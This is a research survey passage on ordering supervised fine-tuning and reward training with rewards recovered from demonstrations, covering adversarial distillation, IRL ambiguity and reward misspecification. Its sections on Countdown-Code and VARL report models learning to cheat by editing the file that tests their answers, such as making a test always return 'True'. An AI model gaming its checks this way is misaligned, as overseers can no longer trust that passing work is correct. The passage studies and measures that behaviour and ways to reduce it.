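Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), learns from GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 user prompts. It starts with one warm-up pass through the data, in which the policy undergoes SFT and the discriminator learns to prefer GPT-5-Chat's responses to the policy's. It then makes two passes of adversarial training with GRPO.

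The ablation removed each half of the warm-up in turn. GPT-4o scored the results on held-out prompts from the training source and on three other prompt sets.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompts from the training source | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| SFT alone, three passes | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Full warm-up, then recovered reward | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Recovered reward without SFT | 49.7 | 49.7 |
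| SFT for the policy, no warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |

The full SFT warm-up added 1.1 points on prompts from the training source and 0.3 on other prompts, though the 0.3 could easily be chance. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7 and 49.8, so the 1.1-point gain is more than a third of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher. Without SFT, the recovered reward still produced a better model than SFT alone, by 0.5 points on prompts from the training source and 1.4 on the others.

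Ye and colleagues attribute the drop in performance from removing SFT to the large initial gap between the student's and teacher's responses, which makes them too easy to tell apart. However, the run without SFT also omitted the discriminator's warm-up, so the 1.1-point drop measures the effect of removing both. Using SFT without the warm-up was worse than omitting both, probably because an untrained discriminator can't distinguish an SFT policy's responses from the teacher's well enough to give useful feedback.

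The balance between discriminator and student may therefore matter more than SFT itself. In the same study, replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion one lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Bou and colleagues found that larger discriminators helped, but their program stops updating the discriminator whenever it gets too far ahead of the policy. That rule may partly serve the purpose that SFT serves in GAD.

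The test has other limits. The differences are small, and the researchers chose each checkpoint partly by its GPT-4o score. On prompts from the training source, the fully trained model's responses averaged 414 tokens, compared with 320 after SFT alone, and GPT-4o may have favoured the longer ones. All the students were already instruction-tuned, so the result provides little evidence about starting from a raw pretrained model.

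Later work has mostly kept the SFT warm-up without testing it again. Ma and colleagues run one pass of SFT, then two of adversarial training on nearly the same data. *SODA* (2026) also starts with SFT on GPT-5-Chat's responses, then trains on preferences. Dense-Path REINFORCE must start with SFT because it computes its reward from two SFT checkpoints.

### How much SFT is too much

Researchers have studied the length of the SFT stage mainly with rewards for solving the task, usually from a verifier. None of the studies in this part used a reward recovered from demonstrations.

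Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then RLVR, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Making eight passes through the same demonstrations instead of two raised scores after SFT but lowered them after RLVR. For Mistral-NeMo-12B, scores after SFT kept rising for four passes, while scores after RLVR levelled off after two. Qwen3-4B scored lower after SFT and RLVR than after RLVR alone, even though SFT alone had improved it substantially.

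The model that scores best after SFT is therefore a risky starting point. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43 per cent of the variation in the score after RLVR. The supervised loss on held-out examples, which rises when a model memorises its training data, was a better predictor. So was the share of problems for which at least one of many attempts is correct. Measuring that share requires a verifier, but the loss requires only spare demonstrations, so a developer could also use it for essays or grant abstracts.

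*EvoLM* (2025), a smaller experiment, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for between one and 32 passes. Performance on unfamiliar tasks peaked at two to four passes, and later reinforcement learning added less to the over-trained models. A smaller gain can just mean that the model started from a higher score, so Kang and colleagues' final scores are better evidence of harm.

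The usual explanation involves entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model that has fitted its demonstrations too closely writes nearly the same thing each time, which leaves reinforcement learning few alternatives to compare. *SignalReasoner* (2026) found that the final SFT checkpoint was a noticeably worse starting point than an earlier one, and attributes this to the loss of entropy. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents a form of SFT that preserves more entropy. Models trained this way improved slowly at first during reinforcement learning, but eventually outperformed those that started from ordinary SFT. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that long SFT suits a model that will have no further training, while early checkpoints can be better starting points for reinforcement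 learning.

Too little SFT can be just as harmful. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning became much more effective once SFT had reduced the training loss from about 0.44 to 0.16. Further SFT reduced the loss to 0.0004, close to memorisation, but neither helped nor hurt the reinforcement learning that followed. Long SFT therefore isn't always damaging, at least when it teaches component skills that reinforcement learning later combines.

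The SFT learning rate matters as well as the number of passes. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to answer medical questions, using rewards from written rubrics. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 7.2 to 20.2. With SFT first, the score reached 25.2 at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, 23.1 at $10^{-6}$ and 20.3 at $10^{-5}$, so the lowest rate helped most and the highest added almost nothing. Because the SFT responses came from another medical model, Baichuan-M2, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of an SFT stage from that of the extra data.

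When SFT and reinforcement learning use the same prompts, SFT can raise the training reward without improving performance on other tasks. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) ran 300 steps of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model for agent tasks. Starting from SFT on an expert's solutions gave a higher training reward than starting from the base model, but performance on validation tasks was no better. The paper suggests that the model learned patterns specific to the training tasks during SFT, and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. GAD also uses the same prompts in both stages, and its warm-up helped more on familiar prompts than on others.

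Excessive SFT could do additional harm when the reward is recovered from demonstrations. A policy that has memorised the demonstrations can reproduce them on the training prompts, and even a perfect discriminator would score these copies no lower than the originals. Training would then stall, although the policy might still write poorly on new prompts. A verifier would keep rewarding correct answers over incorrect ones. This is a reason to use less SFT before training on a recovered reward than before RLVR, but it needs testing.

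SFT can also pass on a fault that later training magnifies. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) introduced the puzzle in which a model can edit the file that tests its answer. They collected about 16,000 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed o4-mini's own version of the tests. About 1.2 per cent of those kept cheated. Without SFT, only two of the eight models they tested learned to cheat during RLVR. After SFT on these solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated at first, but RLVR raised its cheating rate to more than 96 per cent. The effect varied between models, as Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated after the same training.

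### Leaving SFT out

SFT on demonstrations that omit the reasoning can remove a model's ability to reason before answering, which reward training relies on. Damani and colleagues started their story and Countdown-Code policies from SFT checkpoints, but started their bug-fixing policy directly from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They skipped SFT there because the human fixes contained only finished code, and the policy was meant to reason before writing code. Trained with a reward from a verifier and a discriminator, the policy learned to repair more programs while keeping its edits small.

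SFT on bare answers could leave reward training with few correct answers to learn from. On multiplication, Bou and colleagues' SFT model was right only 0.5 per cent of the time without written working. If they had started reward training from that model, about 4 per cent of groups of eight answers would have contained a correct one.

RARO and RAL also succeeded without SFT on the new demonstrations. But neither team reports starting the same adversarial training from an SFT checkpoint, and Damani and colleagues report no such run for bug fixing. The case for leaving SFT out is therefore supported by a good explanation and several successful runs, but not by a direct comparison.

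### Keeping the demonstrations in the reward

SFT followed by RLVR uses the demonstrations once and then relies on a KL penalty to preserve what the policy learned from them. Damani and colleagues' method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), keeps using them. It multiplies the verifier's verdict by the discriminator's score:

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[y\text{ passes the verifier}]\cdot D_\phi(x,y)$$

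VARL gives no reward to a response that fails, and gives a passing response a higher reward if it resembles the demonstrations. It can still begin with SFT, as it did on Countdown-Code.

To compare the two approaches, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on solutions by o4-mini, 10 per cent of which cheated by changing the tests. They then trained that checkpoint with RLVR, using KL weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and with VARL, using a weight of 0.001. During training, the verifier ran whatever tests the policy returned, so cheating could earn full marks. The cheating rate stayed above 96 per cent in all three RLVR runs, but VARL reduced it to 1 per cent. VARL's true accuracy was about 60 per cent, almost as high as that of RLVR with tests the policy couldn't change.

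A rough calculation shows why the KL penalty did so little. Suppose the SFT policy solves 20 per cent of the puzzles honestly and cheats on 5 per cent. A policy that always cheats, in the same way as the SFT policy, has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0. At the largest weight, the penalty is 0.03 and the net reward is 0.97. A policy that always finds an honest solution has a divergence of $\log(1/0.2)$, or about 1.6, and a net reward of 0.98. These net rewards are nearly equal, and cheating is much easier to learn.

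The calculation fits Damani and colleagues' explanation. They point out that a KL penalty compares policies token by token, whereas cheating is a property of the whole response. A policy can cheat by changing a few tokens, for instance by making the test always return "True". The rest of the response can be text the SFT policy would have written anyway, which adds almost nothing to the penalty. Summing the token penalties doesn't solve the problem, because the total still measures how improbable the response was under the SFT policy, not what is wrong with it.

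A discriminator can learn to recognise cheating. Suppose that, among the responses that pass, 80 per cent of those from the policy and 10 per cent of the demonstrations cheat. A perfect discriminator judging by that trait alone would score a cheating response at $0.1/(0.1+0.8)=0.11$ and an honest one at $0.9/(0.9+0.2)=0.82$. VARL's rate of cheating rose around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that by then the discriminator had learned to associate cheating with the policy.

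Multiplying the verdict by the score also works better here than adding them. If an honest attempt succeeds 20 per cent of the time, multiplying gives it an average reward of about 0.16, compared with 0.11 for cheating. Adding gives 1.02 for the honest attempt and 1.11 for cheating, so the policy would still do better by cheating. Damani and colleagues found that the choice between multiplying and adding mattered on Countdown-Code but made little difference to bug fixing.

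The fall to 1 per cent is greater than the theory predicts. A perfect discriminator would push the policy towards the demonstrators' cheating rate of 10 per cent. Below that rate, it would score cheating responses higher than honest ones (0.91 against 0.48 when the policy cheats 1 per cent of the time). Perhaps so few responses cheated by then that GRPO had little to reinforce, or the discriminator was too coarse to detect that cheating was too rare. In either case, longer training might have brought some cheating back.

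The size of VARL's advantage also depends on the model. Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was one of two models that learned to cheat during RLVR even without SFT, and it ended up cheating about 60 per cent of the time. Damani and colleagues thus gave a cheating-prone model demonstrations of cheating and a verifier it could fool. Bou and colleagues used checked demonstrations and a Qwen3 model, and saw little cheating. Their combined reward scored 85.4 on Countdown-Code and 92.5 on multiplication, compared with 85.8 and 93.8 for RLVR. Keeping demonstrations in the reward seems most useful when the verifier misses something important, although locking the test file is an easier remedy when a developer can do it.

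The result was less extreme for story writing, where a Gemini model's verdict replaced the verifier. Training on that verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate than VARL, but more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories. A stronger KL penalty kept the stories more human-like but reduced the gain in win rate. Even with a penalty weight of 0.01, they were less like human stories than VARL's were.

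### Using both losses at once

A third approach keeps the supervised loss during reward training. Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, tested it on simulated control tasks. (GAIL is the adversarial method of Ho and Ermon, and BC is behavioural cloning.) At iteration $t$, their policy minimises

$$L_t=\alpha_t L_{\text{BC}}+(1-\alpha_t)L_{\text{adversarial}},\qquad \alpha_t=\alpha_0^t$$

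They chose $\alpha_0\approx0.933$, which halves the weight of the supervised loss every 10 iterations. The weight is about 0.03 after 50 iterations. Cloning guides the policy at the start, when the discriminator's scores are uninformative, and then fades before it can cause overfitting. The table gives average rewards, and higher is better.

| Task | Cloning | Adversarial training | Cloning, then adversarial training | Both, with cloning fading |
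|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,967 | 2,733 | 1,238 | 3,942 |
| HalfCheetah | −389 | 4,547 | 3,808 | 4,558 |
| Hopper | 1,776 | 3,036 | 14 | 3,554 |
| Reacher | −86.7 | −9.8 | −9.8 | −8.0 |
| Walker2d | 789 | 6,718 | 712 | 6,799.9 |
| Car Racing | 695 | 420 | 595 | 733 |

Ho and Ermon suggested starting adversarial training from a cloned policy, but when Jena and colleagues tried this, it failed badly on Hopper and Walker2d. They had first trained the discriminator on the cloned policy's behaviour, so an unprepared discriminator doesn't explain the failure. They suspect that networks first trained on part of the data generalise worse when training continues on all of it. Their networks for the control tasks were tiny and started from random weights, and each result comes from only three runs. GAD's warm-up helped a pretrained language model, so the failure may not carry over to language.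 The fading supervised loss is still worth trying on language models, and nobody seems to have tested that schedule with a recovered reward.

A constant weight on the supervised loss looks riskier. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compared three recipes on mathematics problems with a verifier: reinforcement learning alone, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and the sum of both losses with the supervised weight fixed at 1. The sum did worst, well behind reinforcement learning alone. The two losses have different scales, so a weight of 1 is arbitrary, and a smaller weight might have worked. In Jelassi and colleagues' feature-matching experiments on code, removing the supervised loss barely changed accuracy.

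The supervised loss may be more useful as a guard against over-optimisation. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only data point is that a person preferred $a$ to $b$, and the reference policy gives those two responses equal probability. DPO then minimises

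$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $\pi(b)$ is zero and $\pi(a)$ isn't. A policy that splits its responses equally between $a$ and $c$ therefore has the same loss as one that always gives $a$, even though $c$ is the worst response. If we add the supervised loss $-\log\pi(a)$, only the policy that always gives $a$ minimizes the total.

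DPO's derivation already includes a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that changing the penalty's weight changes only the size of the update from each example, while adding a supervised term to the loss can also change its direction. They derive this term by cautiously assuming that the true reward is the least favourable one that still fits the preferences reasonably well. Their proof requires data that covers the good responses. In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, the combined loss did better than DPO alone on chat benchmarks.

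Their rewards came from preferences, but SPIN's loss has the same form as DPO's, with a demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own output as the rejected one. SPIN could therefore also move probability to a third, worse response, and a supervised loss on the demonstrations should help prevent that. There is less reason to add this loss when the reward is adversarial, because the discriminator will be trained on the third response once the policy starts generating it.

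### A reward penalty inside the supervised loss

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined SFT and IRL earlier and in a different way. They rewrote inverse soft-Q-learning as the supervised loss plus a temporal-difference term, which compares the value of the text before a token with its value afterwards. For each demonstrated token, the model minimises

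$$-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\lambda\big(V(s_t)+\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)^2$$

The value $V$ is computed from the same unnormalised scores that the model uses to calculate token probabilities, so the method needs no separate value network. The expression in brackets is the recovered reward for the token, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalises large positive or negative rewards. With $\lambda=0$, the method reduces to SFT. The proof that SFT is equivalent to inverse soft-Q-learning assumed no such penalty, so the method differs from SFT when $\lambda$ is positive.

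Suppose the model gives a demonstrated token a probability of 0.5, the value before the token is 3, and $\gamma$ is 1. If the value after the token is 2, the recovered reward is $3-0.69-2=0.31$, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty is only 0.01. If the value after the token is 0, the reward is 2.31 and the penalty is 0.53, nearly as large as the token's supervised loss of 0.69. The value after the token depends on the model's scores at the next position, so the update for one token also depends on the text that follows.

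Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on summarisation, translation and mathematics (GSM8K), using T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model. The method improved accuracy and standard text scores slightly over SFT, most clearly on mathematics. It improved diversity, measured by how little a model's responses overlap, by a larger margin. Rewarding SFT for randomness at each token gave a worse trade-off between diversity and performance. On the smallest subsets of the summarisation data, SFT's scores fell as training went on, while the method's scores didn't.

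The main version uses only the demonstrations and generates no responses during training. Each update took about 4 per cent longer than an SFT update for the smallest T5 model and 31 per cent longer for the largest. A version that added the model's own responses increased diversity further but hardly changed task performance, and for the largest model, generating a batch took longer than the update. The results support adding a reward penalty to SFT, but they don't show whether a supervised loss should continue during on-policy training. The models are also several generations old.

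The same researchers could train T5 with GAIL only from an SFT checkpoint, because the policy's responses had to resemble the data from the start. They also added a supervised loss during training. With PaLM 2, GAIL was very hard to keep stable. These results support GAD's warm-up, although newer instruction-tuned models have learned from a discriminator without a warm-up.

### SFT after reward learning

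*SRFT* (2025) tested SFT after reinforcement learning, using rewards from a verifier. This order gave worse results on every benchmark than doing SFT first. Reinforcement learning had left the model with low entropy, and the entropy stopped changing after about 90 steps of SFT. *SRFT* interprets this as a sign that the model had little capacity left to learn from demonstrations.

No comparable test seems to exist for a recovered reward. If training on the reward had moved the policy beyond the frequencies with which demonstrators gave each response, a long final SFT stage would pull it back towards those frequencies and undo any benefit. If the demonstrations contained only answers, that stage would also train the policy to stop writing out its reasoning. A brief final stage might still restore variety or correct the format, and testing this would take little compute.

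### Evidence for each order

| Order | Evidence | Confounds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then recovered reward | Ye and colleagues: the warm-up added 1.1 points on familiar prompts and 0.3 on others | One model in the ablation; the warm-up also prepared the discriminator; GPT-4o as judge |
| Long SFT, then reinforcement learning | Kang and colleagues: better after SFT, worse after RLVR; *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*: no harm | No recovered rewards; different tasks and models |
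| Recovered reward without SFT on the demonstrations | RARO and RAL beat SFT on most tasks | Instruction-tuned starting models; no matching runs from an SFT checkpoint |
| SFT, then verifier and discriminator together | Damani and colleagues: 1 per cent cheating, compared with over 96 per cent for SFT then RLVR | A cheating-prone model; contaminated demonstrations; editable tests |
| Supervised loss during reward training | Jena and colleagues: a fading loss did best; *Beyond Two-Stage Training*: a fixed weight of 1 did worst | The first used control tasks and small networks; the second used a verifier and one weight |
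| Supervised loss with a reward penalty | Wulfmeier and colleagues: slightly better performance and more diversity than SFT | Older models; no on-policy training in the main version |
| SFT after reinforcement learning | *SRFT*: worse than SFT first on every benchmark | Verifier only; no test with a recovered reward |

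## How can the recovered reward misstate what the demonstrators wanted?

A recovered reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be wrong about what the demonstrators wanted. Several rewards usually explain the same behaviour, a demonstrator's mistakes look like preferences, and a discriminator may learn to recognise who wrote a text instead of how good it is. As Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward doesn't have to be right if it is only used to help a policy imitate. Errors in the reward matter when training takes the policy beyond the demonstrations or when someone uses the reward in a new setting.

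### Several rewards for one behaviour

The online introduction *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that requiring the observed policy to be the only best one would exclude Ng and Russell's reward of zero everywhere, but not rewards arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a reward of 0.000001 for each demonstrated action and zero for any other would still qualify. Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards, which The Gradient describes, favours a reward that is zero in all but a few states, but the demonstrators' real reward may not have that form.

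Rewards of ordinary size are ambiguous too. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding the following term to a reward never changes which policies are best:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next one, and $\Phi$ gives every state an arbitrary number called its potential. The term subtracts on departure from a state whatever it added on arrival. This change, called potential-based shaping, is the only one apart from rescaling the reward that is safe in every environment.

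Suppose people demonstrate how to answer questions with a search engine. They always search, find the right page and answer from it, although they could have answered from memory. Two rewards explain this behavior equally well.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0 | 1 |
| Answering from the right page | 1 | 0 |
| Answering from an empty page | 0 | 0 |
| Answering from memory | 0.6 | 0.6 |
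| Total for searching, then answering | 1 | 1 |
| The same total when the search finds nothing | 0 | 1 |
| The same total when the search works but the second step counts half | 0.5 | 1 |

Reward 2 adds a potential of 1 on the right page to Reward 1. Under both, searching earns 1 and answering from memory earns 0.6. If the search engine breaks, an agent trained on Reward 1 should answer from memory, while one trained on Reward 2 should keep searching even though it finds nothing. Strictly, the potential is for reaching the page, but the demonstrators' searches always reached it, so their behaviour can't show whether the bonus was for reaching the page or for searching. If the second step is discounted by half, answering from memory becomes better under Reward 1, while searching is still better under Reward 2.

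Skalse and Abate prove that, even with a correct model of the demonstrator, none of the standard approaches guarantees a reward whose optimal policies are correct if the discount factor or the consequences of actions change. New starting points do no harm in their framework, but only because it assumes unlimited data about every state. That assumption doesn't hold for language models, which regularly get prompts that no demonstrator answered.

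Part of this problem doesn't arise in text generation, because appending a token always has the same effect and methods such as RARO and RAL score only finished answers. Shaping then adds the same constant to every answer to a prompt, and GRPO subtracts it. The ambiguity matters more for rewards that score unfinished text, where the potentials haven't yet cancelled, and for agents whose tools can change.

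In practice, a term that should cancel can still cause problems. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFIRL, a method for control tasks. LFIRL first trains a diffusion model to imitate the expert, then uses that model to estimate how the value $Q(s,a)$ changes between neighbouring actions. This determines the differences in value between actions within a state but not the state's overall level of value, so the true value is $\hat Q(s,a)+b(s)$ for some unknown offset $b$. LFIRL estimates the offset by requiring that a finished task have a value of zero and that the rewards implied by successive states be small. It then computes the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

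When the researchers left out the offset, results got worse on every task they tried, from mazes to a robot hand turning a pen. In theory, the best policy should stay the same, because leaving out the offset changes the reward by $\gamma b(s')-b(s)$, which is potential-based shaping. The researchers attribute the worse results to poorly calibrated values. That theoretical guarantee also covers only policies trained to the exact optimum, and LFIRL clips extreme rewards, which could stop the terms from cancelling. In language models, results worsened similarly when Li, Vu and colleagues restored value terms that also cancel in theory.

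A language model's probabilities don't determine a unique reward, because adding the same number to the scores of all possible next tokens leaves their probabilities unchanged. Wulfmeier and colleagues' reward penalty partly resolves this ambiguity by linking the value before each token to the value after it.

Demonstrations from more varied settings reduce the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies that reduced it by combining behaviour from several tasks. In the search example, a single demonstration with the search engine down would rule out Reward 2.

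### Mistakes that look like preferences

More settings may not help if the demonstrators are irrational in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.

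A columnist who ends every piece with a cliché may like clichés, or she may dislike them and use them out of habit. Her columns are the same in both cases, so reading more of them won't show which is true.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If $(p,R)$ explains the behaviour, so does a person who wants the exact opposite and plans in the opposite way, and the second program needs only two extra minus signs. Some absurd explanations are also about as short as any can be. One assumes that the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person did. A realistic explanation has to be longer, because it must specify every bias and its size, including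 why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Without assumptions about the planner, an agent could do badly in practice. Whatever policy it follows, some reward consistent with the behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

The first theorem and the bound on losses are solid and hold even for an observer who knows the person's policy and environment perfectly. The argument about simplicity is less secure because it depends on a programming language in which operations such as "reverse the reward" are short, and because the claim that the true explanation is long is a conjecture with informal support.

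Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must share some of these, since they often agree that somebody has acted irrationally. Other researchers have built particular biases, such as short-sightedness, into the planner, or have learned the planner from data by assuming that people are close to rational. These assumptions make it possible to recover a reward, but the reward is only as accurate as the assumptions. Asking the demonstrators which of their choices were mistakes would also help, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and with the order of the questions.

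A discriminator's reward is close to the absurd reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person did. It is high for anything the demonstrators tend to write, including habits they would gladly drop. Pretraining may supply some of the missing normative assumptions, because the discriminator's pretraining text contains many examples of people criticising clichés, weak arguments and arithmetic slips. But training the discriminator to pick out the demonstrations could override those assumptions, because a cliché that the demonstrators use more often than the policy does is evidence that a text is a demonstration.

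### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Most IRL methods avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming a particular planner. Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong that assumption can be before the recovered reward goes wrong too.

| Assumed demonstrator | When the reward has the right best policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | Only if the assumption is exactly right and the demonstrator uses every best action | Never guaranteed |
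| Noisily rational: probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$ | If the real demonstrator takes the best actions most often | If only the noise level $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple condition | If only the size of the bonus is wrong |

The first row helps explain why researchers moved to noisy models. The KL-penalised objective for language models resembles the third row, but has a reference policy in place of pure randomness. If we treat a whole response as one action and assume the reference policy makes every response equally likely, the second and third rows describe the same demonstrator. The condition for finding the best response is then that the demonstrators give it more often than any other.

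Whether training on the recovered reward improves accuracy depends on how the demonstrators' mistakes are distributed. Suppose 40 per cent of demonstrators give the correct answer and the rest divide equally among six wrong ones. SFT would reproduce the 40 per cent. Training on the recovered reward with half the original KL weight would raise it to 73 per cent, because the correct answer is more common than any single mistake. Now suppose 30 per cent are correct and 70 per cent share one misconception. SFT would give the correct answer 30 per cent of the time, and the same reward training would cut that to 16 per cent.

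These results consider only whether a reward has exactly the right best policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, measures how large the errors are. It uses a distance between rewards that ignores scale and shaping. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in reverse order. The paper concludes that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors".

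Suppose the demonstrators can give one of two responses, A or B, and prefer A. A noisily rational person with their preferences would choose A 50.5 per cent of the time, but a slight habit lowers this to 49.5 per cent. The recovered reward then ranks B above A, and its distance from the true reward is 1. The error hardly matters if the demonstrators barely care which response they give, but it is serious if they care a great deal and are bad at acting on their preference. We can't tell which is the case from the two percentages.

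The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and they are about using rewards to record what people want, not to help with imitation. The 2022 paper also gives some reasons for optimism. A slightly wrong discount presumably leads to slightly wrong policies. Knowing in advance that the true reward belongs to a restricted set, such as rewards given for a single event, can remove the cases where a wrong discount does harm. But it's hard to say what that set would be for essays.

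A model of the demonstrators can also be wrong about which options they had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that this error can be catastrophic in some cases. For example, suppose someone has ten minutes to answer a question and writes 200 words. A method that assumes they could just as easily have written 2,000 will infer that they prefer short answers.

### Who wrote the text, or how good it is

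A discriminator is trained to tell whether a demonstrator or the policy wrote a response. Quality helps with this only when the demonstrations are better than the policy's responses and there is no easier clue, but length, formatting and word choice are often easier clues.

Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they used VARL to train a policy to write stories, with a Gemini model judging quality. They compared a discriminator that read the full story with one that read a short description, also written by a Gemini model, of the plot, style, tone and similar traits. With full stories, the policy earned a lower reward from the quality verdict and training was less stable. The discriminator relied heavily on length, so the length of the policy's stories swung widely.

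One would expect these swings from a discriminator that always lags slightly behind the policy. If human stories are longer than the policy's, the discriminator rewards extra words. The policy then overshoots. Once the discriminator learns that the longest stories are now the policy's, it starts to reward shorter ones, and neither phase improves the plot.

Descriptions hide a text's length from the discriminator, but researchers have to decide what a description should contain. If it doesn't mention clumsy sentences, the discriminator can't penalise them. Hiding length also doesn't guarantee that the discriminator will rely on quality instead. Damani and colleagues' discriminator also read descriptions, and the stories barely improved when they trained on it alone. R-AIRL's answer matching also makes style less useful as a clue, but it can't be applied to essays because they have no answers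 to match.

Bou and colleagues expect superficial clues to become less useful to the discriminator as training continues. For instance, once the policy uses headings as often as the demonstrators do, the discriminator can no longer use headings to tell them apart and has to find another difference. On this view, adversarial training starts with formatting and moves on to substance, as far as the discriminator's ability allows.

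The first half of the argument follows from the formula for a perfect discriminator, which gives no weight to traits that appear equally often in the demonstrations and the policy's outputs. The second half is an empirical claim, because the next difference the discriminator detects could also be superficial. The best evidence for it comes from multiplication, where the discriminator's scores kept tracking the policy's errors. But a bare number has almost no style, so this experiment provides little evidence about how a discriminator would move from style to substance in an essay.

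An experiment on research abstracts comes closer. Bou and colleagues always told the policy to write a credible abstract for a research paper, without mentioning biomedicine, and used only biomedical abstracts as demonstrations. By the end of training, nearly all of the policy's abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied as at the start. The discriminator had clearly learned more than formatting. But a topic is easy to detect from vocabulary, so this result doesn't show that the discriminator could tell good abstracts from bad ones.

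In Bou and colleagues' work on grant abstracts, the discriminator's accuracy repeatedly fell and recovered on the policy's latest abstracts but stayed high on older, stored ones. They interpret this as the policy finding a series of new tricks, each of which worked until the discriminator adapted. Cycling between a few old tricks, as with story length, could produce similar swings. The high accuracy on stored abstracts is evidence against cycling, since a policy gains little by returning to a trick that the discriminator still recognises, but this evidence is limited because the discriminator was also training on stored abstracts. In Damani and colleagues' program repairs, the discriminator still relied on the size of the edits at the end of training.

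Even with a perfect curriculum, the policy ends up matching the demonstrators, including their faults. If 20 per cent of human texts contain a typing error but only 2 per cent of the policy's do, an error suggests that a human wrote the text, so the policy would get a higher reward by making typing errors.

### Doing better than the demonstrators

SFT on the same texts would also teach the policy to make typing errors in about 20 per cent of its responses. It would not push the rate higher, because it imitates the texts without modelling a goal that the errors might serve or frustrate. A discriminator that kept training would stop rewarding errors once the policy reached the same rate. A recovered reward that stays fixed can push the policy beyond what the demonstrators did. This helps if the reward has captured their aim, but if it has captured their typing errors, the policy can end up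 making them more often than the demonstrators did.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, argue that ordinary IRL can't do much better than its demonstrators because it looks for a reward that makes them near-optimal. Their method, T-REX, asks for one more thing: a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It then looks for a reward that explains the ranking. For demonstrations $i$ and $j$, the probability that $j$ is the better one is

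$$P(j\text{ better than }i)=\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)}$$

and T-REX adjusts the reward $\hat r$ to make the given ranking as probable as possible. A reward of zero everywhere gives every pair a probability of one half, so a single pair of unequal demonstrations is enough to count against it.

For example, a robot might be meant to run as far as it can, with three demonstrations that cover 1, 2 and 3 metres. Treating them all as near-optimal gives a method no basis for assigning a higher reward to 6 metres. If the demonstrations are ranked from shortest to longest, with the longest as the best, the method can infer that further is better.

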